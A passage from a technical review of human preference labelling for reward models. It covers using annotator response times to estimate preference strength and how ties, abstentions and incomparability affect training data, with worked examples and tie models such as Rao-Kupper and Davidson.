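The researchers tested for fatigue by checking whether each student's pace changed over the 60 pairs, and it stayed stable. This does not rule out fatigue, because tired annotators can keep up their pace by reading less carefully. In a survey afterwards, four students reported no fatigue and three reported some. Of those three, one said it would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

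The students agreed with one another on only 51.9% of overall preferences, barely more than chance. The paper attributes this mainly to real differences in taste, since the students seemed to weigh qualities such as empathy and engagement differently. Another version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* acknowledges that fatigue and noise may have contributed. No student judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual students' inconsistency.

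## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Annotators usually take longer over pairs they find hard to judge, so a quick answer can indicate a strong preference. A program can record the time without extra work for the annotator. Several methods use these times to estimate how much better one output is than the other, which a label of "A" or "B" does not show.

Knowing the strength of a preference helps predict preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. *ResponseRank* points out that an annotator who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B probably prefers B to C. Strength also matters when a policy has to choose between a safe option and a risky one, because the risk may be worth taking only if the preference for the better outcome is strong.

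### Average choice divided by average time

In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference $v$ moves the evidence to the threshold $a$ sooner. Suppose a choice of A counts as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. If the annotator chooses A with probability $P$, the average choice is $2P - 1$, which works out as $\tanh(av)$. Dividing this by the average time gives

$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

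As long as the threshold stays the same, this ratio is proportional to preference strength. The formula uses only decision time, which excludes the *non-decision time* people spend taking in the options and pressing a button.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and a project collects 100 answers about a pair with $v = 2$. About 98 answers favour A, so the average choice is 0.96. The average time is 0.48, and their ratio is 2. On another pair with $v = 4$, all 100 answers will probably favour A in an average time of 0.25, which gives a ratio of 4. The choices alone can't show how strong the second preference is, because the vote would probably be unanimous at $v = 10$ too. The Bradley-Terry model fits a unanimous vote best with an infinite difference in reward.

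The table shows how many labels without response times are needed to estimate $v$ as precisely as 100 labels with them. The figures come from the model's formulas, with a known threshold of 1.

| Strength of preference ($v$) | Preferred option chosen | Labels without times that match 100 with times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 73% | about 120 |
| 1 | 88% | about 180 |
| 2 | 98% | about 680 |
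| 3 | 99.8% | about 3,400 |

Response times add almost no information about preference strength when preferences are weak, because the split in annotators' choices already measures it. Response times help most when nearly all annotators choose the same option.

### Finding one person's favourite option

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the ratio in a program that tries to find a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. The program chooses which pair to show next and learns from each answer. The method assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, that the person keeps the same threshold, and that the non-decision time is constant and known.

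For each pair, the program divides the average choice by the average time. It then uses linear regression to find the feature weights that best fit these ratios. Li and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers to each pair grows, the estimates converge to the true weights divided by $a$. Dividing every weight by the same number does not change the order of the options, so the program can still find the favourite.

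A program without response times could instead present mainly close pairs, where choices are more informative. But close pairs take longer to answer, and it isn't known in advance which pairs are close.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate new answers and times. In all three datasets, the program identified the favourite more reliably with times than without them, and the version that asked mainly about close pairs did worse than both. Using the total response time instead of the decision time made little difference. The main text plots the gains but gives no average figure. Because the simulated answers and times came from the drift-diffusion model, these tests can't show how well the method would work on the real participants.

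### Learning from pairs that appear only once

The ratio holds between the average choice and the average response time, so Li and colleagues need several answers to the same pair. Dividing a single choice by its own response time would overstate the preference strength on average, because very short times produce very large ratios.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the need for repeated pairs by training a second model to predict the average time for each pair. The simplest way to use the prediction is to choose the strength $r$ that minimises $(Y - rt)^2$, where $Y$ is the choice ($+1$ or $-1$) and $t$ is the predicted time. However, any mistake in $t$ then passes straight into $r$. Their *orthogonal loss* also uses the actual time $T$ and a rough first estimate of the strength, $\tilde r$, which can come from choices alone:

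$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\right)^2.$$

With enough data, the best fit for a pair with true strength $r_0$ and true average time $t_0$ is

$$r = \tilde r + (r_0 - \tilde r)\,\frac{t_0}{t}.$$

Suppose the true strength is 2, the first estimate is 1.8 (10% too low), and the predicted time is 20% too high. The simple loss gives a strength of 1.67, which is 17% too low. The orthogonal loss gives 1.97, which is only 1.7% too low. This error is the product of the first estimate's 10% error and the simple loss's 17% error, so two rough models can produce an accurate estimate.

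Sawarni and colleagues assume that all annotators share one reward function, and their main analysis also treats the threshold and the non-decision time as known. They prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of an estimate using their loss grows only linearly. They extend the guarantee to more complex reward models, including neural networks, where errors in the predicted times again have only a second-order effect.

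Their experiments used only simulated response times. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images. The researchers treated the scores from an existing model, PickScore, as the true reward and generated new choices and times from them. The orthogonal loss gave clearly smaller errors than the simple loss or choices alone, although the paper shows this only as curves. The experiment supports the mathematics but does not test whether real annotators' times follow the model.

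### Averaging over anonymous annotators

When annotators have different tastes, their pooled choices don't reveal the average strength of preference, because a vote counts the same however strongly the person feels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* weights each vote by how quickly the person cast it. The method lets $v$ differ between annotators but assumes they share one threshold, which it estimates from the response times.

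The method estimates the average preference by multiplying each choice by a weight and averaging the results. If the threshold is 1, an answer after 0.25 time units has a weight of 3. The weight falls to about 1 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit and almost nothing after 2 units. Twenty people who choose A after 0.25 units would therefore outweigh 80 people who choose B after 1 unit. Giving strong preferences more weight is deliberate, because the paper takes the utilitarian view that a decision should maximise average benefit. But if some people are simply quicker than others, the method gives them extra influence regardless of how much they care.

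The researchers prove that the estimate converges to the true average as the number of labels grows, even if each annotator gives only one anonymous label. In practice, the method is sensitive to accidental clicks. With a threshold of 1, a click after 0.1 time units has a weight of 9, the same as nine answers after 0.5 units combined. The estimate of the threshold also depends mainly on the fastest answers.

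In simulations, the new estimate's error kept falling as labels were added, even after the choice-only estimate's error had stopped falling. The researchers also tested the method on real response times from a study in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward that day and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used the average of the results as the correct answer. They then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples.

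With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimated and correct feature weights was about 0.998 with response times, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 without them. A value of 1 means the estimate gives the features exactly the right relative weights. Adding response times reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is modest evidence in favour of using response times. The task was well suited to them because every question had the same short format, with only two numbers that changed, so reading time would have varied little.

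### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. It doesn't need an exact formula relating time to strength. Each group contains comparisons by one annotator, with responses of similar length. The method sorts them from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones, while still scoring the preferred response higher in each pair. If an annotator takes 4, 7 and 12 seconds over three comparisons, the method uses only the order of those times. A comparison alone in its group receives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

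In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When a drift-diffusion model generated the answers, the reward model predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly without response times and 77.7% with times ranked within groups. When the researchers ignored differences in speed and ranked everyone's times together, accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than without times.

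The results were much less encouraging with real annotators. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, which records how long each annotation took. They used one of the four labels for each comparison and repeated the training 30 times. The table shows the average scores on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models identify better responses.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
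|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry model) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Strength stated by the annotator (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than not ranking. Using agreement between annotators raised the score by 3 percentage points. The smaller gain from stated preference strength could be due to chance.

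Agreement costs much more to collect than response times because it requires several labels for each comparison. With agreement, the method matched the ordinary model using about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four labels instead of one, so the project would have paid for nearly three times as many labels. The gain also depended on how the method used agreement. When the researchers used it as a target probability in the ordinary loss, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

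MultiPref may be a poor test of whether response times reflect preference strength. Besides choosing a response, its annotators had to rate the strength of their preference, judge qualities such as truthfulness and justify their choices, and the recorded time covered all of this. Someone with a strong preference may have chosen quickly and then spent several minutes explaining why.

Individual response times would be noisy even without these extra tasks. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right and the threshold were 1, an annotator would answer a pair with a strong preference ($v = 2$) faster than a near tie ($v = 0.1$) only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

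### Reading time, breaks and skimming

Reading time is a bigger problem for text than for images. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for visual tasks, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text. At 250 words a minute, two 100-word responses take 48 seconds to read, and two 400-word responses take 192 seconds. If the annotator then spends 5 seconds deciding on each pair, using the total time would make the preference between the short responses look almost four times as strong as the preference between the long ones.

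Even very short texts take time to read. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed online workers who judged whether words were positive or negative. When the workers picked one word from a list and labeled it, each extra word on the list added about 0.6 seconds. Ranking the whole list took about 4.4 extra seconds per word.

A project could subtract an estimated reading time, but this only works if annotators read everything. Grouping responses by length made little difference in the MultiPref experiment, and *ResponseRank* suggests that annotators may have skimmed the longer texts. Skimming is especially harmful because an annotator who glances at two responses and picks the better formatted one appears to have a strong preference. Ghafouri and colleagues would flag unusually fast labels for review, while response-time methods treat them as the strongest preferences.

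Breaks have the opposite effect. If 99 answers take 5 seconds each and one takes half an hour because the annotator went to lunch, the average rises to 23 seconds, and the ratio Li and colleagues use falls to about a fifth of its correct value. *ResponseRank* is less vulnerable because the interrupted comparison goes to the bottom of its group. The method for anonymous annotators gives the slow answer almost no weight, so that method effectively loses one vote.

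Annotators can differ in speed because of how they read or how cautious they are. A cautious annotator has a higher threshold $a$. Choices alone measure $2av$, so this annotator's preferences look stronger than they are. The ratio measures $v/a$, which makes the same preferences look weaker than they are. Multiplying the two estimates gives $2v^2$, which does not depend on the threshold. Li and colleagues tested an estimator based on this product, adapted from earlier research, but it performed less consistently than the simple ratio. It also needs repeated answers to the same pair, which large preference datasets rarely have.

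Li and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing because people's attention varies. They suggest using eye tracking to filter out inattentive answers, but response times would then lose their main advantage, that they cost almost nothing to collect.

### Response times under a deadline

A deadline distorts the estimated strength (average choice divided by average time), whether annotators lower their threshold or keep it and sometimes run out of time. The table shows both cases. Without a deadline, the threshold is 1 and the estimate is correct. In the third and fourth columns, the annotator keeps this threshold and the project discards answers that would take longer than 1 time unit. In the last two columns, the annotator halves the threshold and the project keeps every answer.

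| True strength ($v$) | Average time, no deadline | Average time, timeouts discarded | Estimated strength | Average time, threshold halved | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 2.31 | 0.19 | 4.00 |

Halving the threshold doubles every estimate of preference strength. If a project collects some labels under a deadline tight enough to halve the threshold and others without a deadline, the hurried annotators will appear to have preferences twice as strong. Their choices alone would suggest weaker preferences, because hurried answers are less consistent.

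Discarding timeouts distorts the estimates unevenly. The weakest preference in the table looks almost twice as strong as it is, while the strongest is overestimated by only 15%, so dividing all the estimates by the same number can't correct them. If the project stores the timeouts and the time limit, it can at least model the missing answers.

Real annotators may also lower their threshold as the deadline approaches, as the people Ritz and colleagues studied seem to have done. In that case, there is no single value of $a$, and the ratio is no longer simple to interpret.

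Researchers could follow *ResponseRank* and compare response times only between labels collected under the same time limit. They would then not mistake different limits for differences in preference, but this would not restore information the deadline had removed. When the threshold is halved, the chance that an annotator answers the strong preference faster than the near tie falls from 73% to about 59%.

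## What annotators mean when they decline to choose

When an annotator clicks "can't tell", the label records that they didn't choose, but not why. People decline to choose for at least five reasons, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Reason | Example | Button |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are equally good | Two responses name the same capital city in almost the same words | Tie |
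| Each output is better in a different respect, and the annotator can't trade one off against the other | One reply to a bereaved user gives complete legal advice in a cold tone, and the other is warm but leaves out a step | Incomparable |
| The annotator lacks the knowledge or time to judge | Two proofs reach opposite conclusions, and the annotator has never studied the subject | Skip, with "can't judge" as the reason |
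| Both outputs are unacceptable | Both responses recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller | Both bad |
| The annotator wants to save effort | Two long responses appear at the end of a shift, and the annotator doesn't read them | Skip |

"Both bad" is a judgment about whether the responses are acceptable, so an annotator can choose it and still prefer one of them. For example, an annotator may consider the doses in both responses dangerous but prefer the response with the lower one, so an interface should let them give a preference as well. No button reliably identifies annotators who are saving effort, because few will admit that they didn't read the responses, and they will click whatever finishes the pair fastest.

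### Testing whether two outputs are equal

Suppose an annotator won't choose between responses A and B. To find out whether the two are equally good or incomparable, researchers can improve A slightly, for example by correcting a spelling mistake, and ask again. If A and B were equally good, the annotator should now prefer the improved A. If the annotator still won't choose, the two are probably incomparable. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

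An annotator can also fail to choose the improved A over B because they don't notice small differences. Suppose they only notice differences of more than 1 point, and that A is worth 0, B 0.5 and the improved A 1.1. They prefer the improved A to the original, but they can't tell whether either version is better than B, even though all three are comparable. Improving B by the same amount would reveal this, because the improved B would be worth 1.6 and the annotator would prefer it to A.

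The lead of the improved A over B and the lead of the improved B over A always add up to the sum of the two improvements. If each improvement is large enough to notice, at least one of those leads must be too. Researchers should therefore test both improvements and suspect incomparability only if neither settles the choice.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 study by Danan and Ziegelmeyer of choices between a lottery and a sum of cash. People could commit at once to a slightly better version of the lottery or of the cash, or keep both original options open and choose a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people who turned down both improved versions could not compare the lottery with the cash. But some of these people may have waited because they expected to know more about their finances in a week.

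A labelling project could run the same test by editing responses. Each pair would need at least two more comparisons, so the test is more practical for a sample of pairs than for a whole dataset.

### Several priorities within one person

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain why a person may be unable to choose between two options even when they understand both. In their model, a person has several priorities and a separate ranking of the options for each. For example, someone deciding which way a runaway trolley should go may want to save as many people as possible and protect their family. They feel conflict if the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers, but are indifferent if the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

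The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Let $s^+$ be the evidence for A, weighted by the importance of each priority, and let $s^-$ be the evidence for B. The total $r = s^+ + s^-$ shows how much the choice matters, and the difference $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$ shows how clearly the evidence favours A. With two thresholds, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$, the person is

- indifferent if $r < \tau_r$,
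- conflicted if $r \geq \tau_r$ but $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$,
- and otherwise prefers the option with more evidence.

Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4, and both thresholds are 0.25. Response A is more accurate by 0.5 and response B is kinder by 0.7, so the evidence is 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. The total, 0.58, is well above the first threshold, but the difference, 0.02, is well below a quarter of the total, so the annotator is conflicted. As in the small-improvement test, the annotator is still conflicted if A becomes more accurate by another 0.1.

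In a second pair, A is more accurate by 0.1 and B is kinder by 0.1. The evidence is 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, and the annotator is indifferent because the total is only 0.10. The difference is 0.02, as in the first pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so it treats this trivial choice as the same near tie as the agonising first one.

Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study to show that people experience this kind of conflict. In the interviews, 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation decisions. Flanigan and Si found that 18 of them showed signs of indecision, and eight did so on at least two of the decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs also included hedging and self-correction, which are common whenever people think aloud, so 18 probably overstates how many were truly torn.

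Some priorities also depend on cases that the annotator can't see. An annotator who wants each social group to receive its fair share of kidneys can't judge one case without knowing who received the other kidneys. So they may decline to choose between two patients even though they can easily tell the two apart.

### Forced answers and reported indecision in simulations

Flanigan and Si used 40 simulated people to estimate how much harm forced choices do. Each person gave different weights to five features. The simulated people compared candidates for some benefit, such as a kidney, and a program used their answers to estimate their weights. The program selected the comparisons that were expected to be most informative.

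In the first set of simulations, people had to answer even when they were conflicted or indifferent, and the program interpreted every answer with the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much value the program's later decisions lost. It gives the average loss as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the largest possible on any single decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

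| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm to ordinary decisions, but the learned weights were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the maximum. This matters if a developer treats the weights as a description of what someone values. The bias towards similar candidates did the most damage because it shifted the weights in a consistent direction, whereas coin flips did not systematically shift them towards any feature.

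In the second set, some of the simulated people could report being conflicted or indifferent. The table gives the results with both thresholds set to 0.4. The error in the weights is at most 2.

| What happened in undecided cases | Average loss after 25 comparisons | Error in the weights after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People reported their indecision, and the program learned from it | 0.03% | 0.014 |
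| People chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| People reported their indecision, and the program discarded the pair | 1.8% | 0.34 |

With reported indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 comparisons, less than a third of the error that remained after 100 forced answers. The program therefore needed at most a quarter as many questions to reach that accuracy. A forced answer to a close comparison is nearly random and gives little information about the weights, whereas a report of conflict indicates that the evidence on the two sides almost balances, which only a narrow range of weights can explain.

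The savings are probably much larger than a real project would achieve. The simulated people reported indifference whenever the total evidence was below the threshold, and only then. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding. They also note that reports of indecision may help less when a program chooses its questions less carefully. Even in the simulations, forced answers did better when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most pairs.

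The program learned almost as fast when the simulated people used a single answer for both conflict and indifference. One "undecided" button may therefore be enough for learning how someone weighs their priorities. But the simulated people always knew the facts and never skipped a pair out of laziness. A real project would still need a separate "can't judge" button, because an annotator who doesn't understand two proofs reveals nothing about the quality of the proofs.

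### Incomparability in reinforcement learning

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats incomparability as a fourth answer, alongside the two preferences and indifference. It distinguishes annotators who give this answer because they lack information, misunderstand the question or are irrational from those who see a real conflict between the options, and it deals only with the second group.

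It assumes that every clip has several hidden scores, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. An annotator who sees that one clip is much better on every score should prefer it. If the clips are equal on every score, the annotator should be indifferent. If each clip is much better on a different score, the annotator should call them incomparable.

To turn this into probabilities, Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\delta_i$ be the first clip's advantage on objective $i$, and let $\bar\delta$ be its average advantage. Each answer has a strength:

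- first clip preferred: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$
- second clip preferred: $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$
- equal: $\alpha$
- incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$

The probability of an answer is $e$ to the power of its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how readily the annotator answers "equal" and "incomparable", and $\gamma$ represents how sensitive they are to conflict. The table gives the probabilities for two objectives when $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$.

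| First clip's advantage in speed and safety | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| 4 and −3 | 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 97% |

If speed and safety counted equally, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict an even split for both the second and third rows. In the last row, making the faster clip even faster doesn't resolve the conflict.

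Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes training harder. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, repeatedly adjusting the difference between two rewards to reduce the loss leads towards the single best value. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves as they require has this property. "Incomparable" fits well if the first clip is faster and the second safer, and equally well if the reverse is true, but poorly in between, where the clips are equal. Training can therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

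The model also treats easy trade-offs as hard ones. With the constants in the table, if the first clip is 6 points faster and only half a point less safe, the annotator calls the pair incomparable about 84% of the time. A smaller $\gamma$ would lower that rate. In the model by Flanigan and Si, someone who cares equally about speed and safety would choose the faster clip, which seems more realistic. With real data, the program would also learn a conflict that doesn't exist if annotators used the "incomparable" button when they were confused.

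### Choosing between patients with and without a coin

Experiments show that letting people decline to choose changes their answers. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, number of child dependents and number of alcoholic drinks per day. Everyone judged the same 15 pairs. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. In every pair, both groups gave the most votes to the same patient.

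| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to pick a patient | 83% | 17% | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |

When participants had to choose, the more popular patient received 83% of the answers. When they could also choose a coin flip, that patient's share was 77% if the coin flips were split evenly and 89% if they were discarded. The even split would have matched the forced result if a coin flip meant no preference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice. Many participants therefore leaned towards one patient but did not want that leaning to decide who received the kidney.

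One pair of patients shows how misleading a forced choice can be. Of the 60 people who had to choose, 54 picked the same patient, which would imply a large difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. When people could flip a coin instead, 35 out of 62 did, and only 22 picked that patient.

McElfresh and colleagues report a similar pattern for patients who differ only in whether they have three drinks or four. Participants who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most prefer a coin flip when that is an option. In the small-improvement test, this would look like incomparability, since one patient is slightly better by the participants' own standards and most still don't choose that patient. But the patients are otherwise identical, so the choice involves no trade-off, and participants probably thought that one drink shouldn't decide who lives.

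Flipping a coin is also a decision, and some people may choose it because it seems fair. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl let people leave a choice between two bets to a random device. Among those who did so more than once, half were never willing to pay a small amount to use the device, and about a third always were. This suggests that some people want a random decision while others use one because they can't decide, so the wording of the option may matter. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which put similar questions to language models, also tried alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

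In a larger experiment, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each and the option to flip a coin instead of choosing. They tested which explanation best predicted each person's answers, leaving out 26 people who never used the coin. For 29 of the remaining 106, the best explanation was that they flipped the coin when the patients differed little, and for 22 it was that they flipped it when both patients were attractive candidates. A neural network, which doesn't explain the answers, predicted best for 30. The rule that people are undecided unless one patient is better in every respect was not the best for anyone.

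That last result is evidence against treating every trade-off as incomparable. The other counts are weaker evidence. The researchers fitted each explanation to only 20 answers per person and tested it on another 20, so which explanation did best could easily be due to chance.

### Does deferring make choices more consistent?

Consumers also put off choices when they can. Across seven studies, *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) found that people are more likely to defer when no option has a decisive advantage. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a marketing article, argues that merely offering a no-choice option can change people's choices, even if nobody selects it.

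Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether the chance to defer makes people's remaining choices more consistent. In two laboratory experiments, they showed students and others at the University of St Andrews all 26 combinations of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset each time, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants won the headset they chose from a randomly selected combination. Deferring on that combination cost a winner £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, but changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

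Of the 282 people in the analysis, 154 could defer. About a third of those 154 did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the combinations. People contradicted themselves if, for example, they chose headset X over Y in one combination and Y over X in another. Among people who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant only in the pooled data from the two experiments.

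Some of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated that random choices would almost never have been consistent for people who had to choose every time, but would have been consistent 9.8% of the time for people who could defer. Subtracting these rates reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. The subjects weren't choosing at random, so the correction is only approximate, but it suggests that the raw gap exaggerates the benefit of being able to defer. A third experiment, with money lotteries, found no significant overall difference in consistency between the groups.

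Being able to defer may mainly help people who find decisions difficult. Among the third of participants who rated themselves most indecisive on a questionnaire, 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. However, participants completed the questionnaire at the end of each session, after making their choices, so those who had just struggled may have rated themselves as more indecisive.

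### The case against an opt-out

The most obvious objection to an opt-out is that annotators will use it to avoid work. People do use one even when there is nothing to decide. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues sometimes offered only one headset, so deferring could only cost participants money. Yet 58 people deferred, about four in ten of those who could defer and had passed the comprehension quiz. The researchers left them out of the results above. These people used the opt-out for reasons its designers didn't intend, but not necessarily out of laziness, since some may have been rejecting the headset and others may have misunderstood the option.

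Removing the skip button doesn't make annotators read the responses. Suppose an annotator ignores 20 of 100 pairs. Without a skip button, they can click the left response each time, which produces about 10 wrong labels if the order is random. With one, they may leave 20 gaps instead, which the project can see and fill. But the button could also tempt people who would otherwise have read the responses. None of these experiments measured that effect in paid labelling, where the temptation is greatest because skipping is faster than reading.

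The objection that people use the option at different rates has better support. In the kidney experiment with 40 pairs, one person in five never flipped a coin. In the headset experiments, about two thirds never deferred, while eight people deferred on all or nearly all of the combinations. If a project discards abstentions, decisive annotators therefore supply most of its labels for difficult pairs, and their tastes may differ from everyone else's. Forcing a choice includes more people, but the questionnaire results suggest that indecisive people give less consistent answers when they have to choose. A project can check for this problem by recording who abstained and giving the same pairs to several annotators.

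An opt-out can also discard weak but real preferences. In the kidney experiment, about 71% of the answers replaced by a coin flip would probably have favoured the same patient. Dhar notes that having to choose may also help people construct a preference, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people in the forced group became more consistent as the experiment went on.

A project could keep both pieces of information by asking annotators who abstain which output they would pick if they had to, and treating the answer as a leaning instead of a full preference. Annotators would also have less reason to abstain to save time, because they would still have a question to answer. The follow-up would suit ties and conflicts, but not "can't judge", because those annotators would only be guessing.

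## How ties and abstentions enter the training data

A project that lets annotators abstain can drop the abstentions, count each one as half a vote for each side, make the annotators choose after all, or train the reward model to predict "undecided" as a third outcome.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses. Forty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 40 are undecided. B is the longer response. The table shows what the Bradley-Terry model learns if the project drops the undecided answers, splits them between A and B, or forces a choice.

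| Treatment of the 40 undecided answers | Votes for A and B | A's share | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40, 20 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Count half for each side | 60, 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Force a choice; annotators guess at random | 60, 40 on average | 60% on average | about 0.41 |
| Force a choice; annotators pick the longer response | 40, 60 | 40% | −0.41 |

If undecided annotators habitually pick the longer response, B, then B ranks above A even though annotators with a preference chose A two to one. Collecting more labels would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

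Random guesses don't favour either response, but they add noise. In about three out of four batches like this one, A's share would fall between 57% and 63%, and the learned difference between 0.28 and 0.53. Half votes give the same average without this noise. A project that relies on guesses needs about 70% more labels to estimate A's share with the same precision.

### When each treatment is right

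Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each option, which suits annotators who are indifferent. A forced choice is better for annotators who lean one way but consider the difference too small to report. If the 40 undecided annotators leaned towards A at the 71% rate estimated from the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, a forced choice would give A 68% of the votes and a difference of 0.77. Half votes would underestimate A's lead, while dropping the undecided answers would give a result close to that of the forced choice.

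Dropping abstentions works well when they carry no information about the responses, such as when an annotator skips a comparison because a video failed to load. Dropping them is harmless only if abstaining is unrelated to which response the annotator would have preferred. A's 67% is correct if the undecided annotators would also have split two to one in favour of A. If 30 of the 40 undecided annotators would have preferred B, opinion is evenly divided, and dropping them creates a false preference for A through selection bias.

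Whether dropping abstentions is harmless also depends on what the reward model takes into account. Suppose half the annotators are specialists, who abstain more often than the others.

| Annotators | Prefer A | Prefer B | Undecided | A's share of the votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generalists | 36 | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| 50 specialists | 4 | 11 | 35 | 27% |
| All 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

The totals are the same as before, but three-quarters of the votes now come from generalists. If the undecided annotators in each group would have voted like the rest of their group, A's true share is 53%. A reward model that receives the annotator's group as an input can learn each group's share, and the project can then average the two. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it learns 67%.

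Recording the group does not help if the specialists' abstentions are linked to their preferences. For example, they may have noticed a flaw in A but not been sure how serious it was. The project would then have to ask them which way they leaned.

Dropping these comparisons also leaves the reward model with fewer close pairs to learn from. It did worse than forcing an answer in simulations by Flanigan and Si.

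### Models with a third outcome

In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + \theta e^{R(B)}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that the model accounts for judges who cannot detect small differences and so call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, $\log\theta$. If $\theta = 1$, the threshold is zero and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. If $\theta = 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time.

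Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{R(A)}e^{R(B)}}}{D}, \qquad D = e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{R(A)}e^{R(B)}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ is the odds of a tie between two equally good responses, so $\nu = 1$ again means they tie half the time. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins for A to wins for B to depend only on their rewards, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model but not in the Rao-Kupper model.

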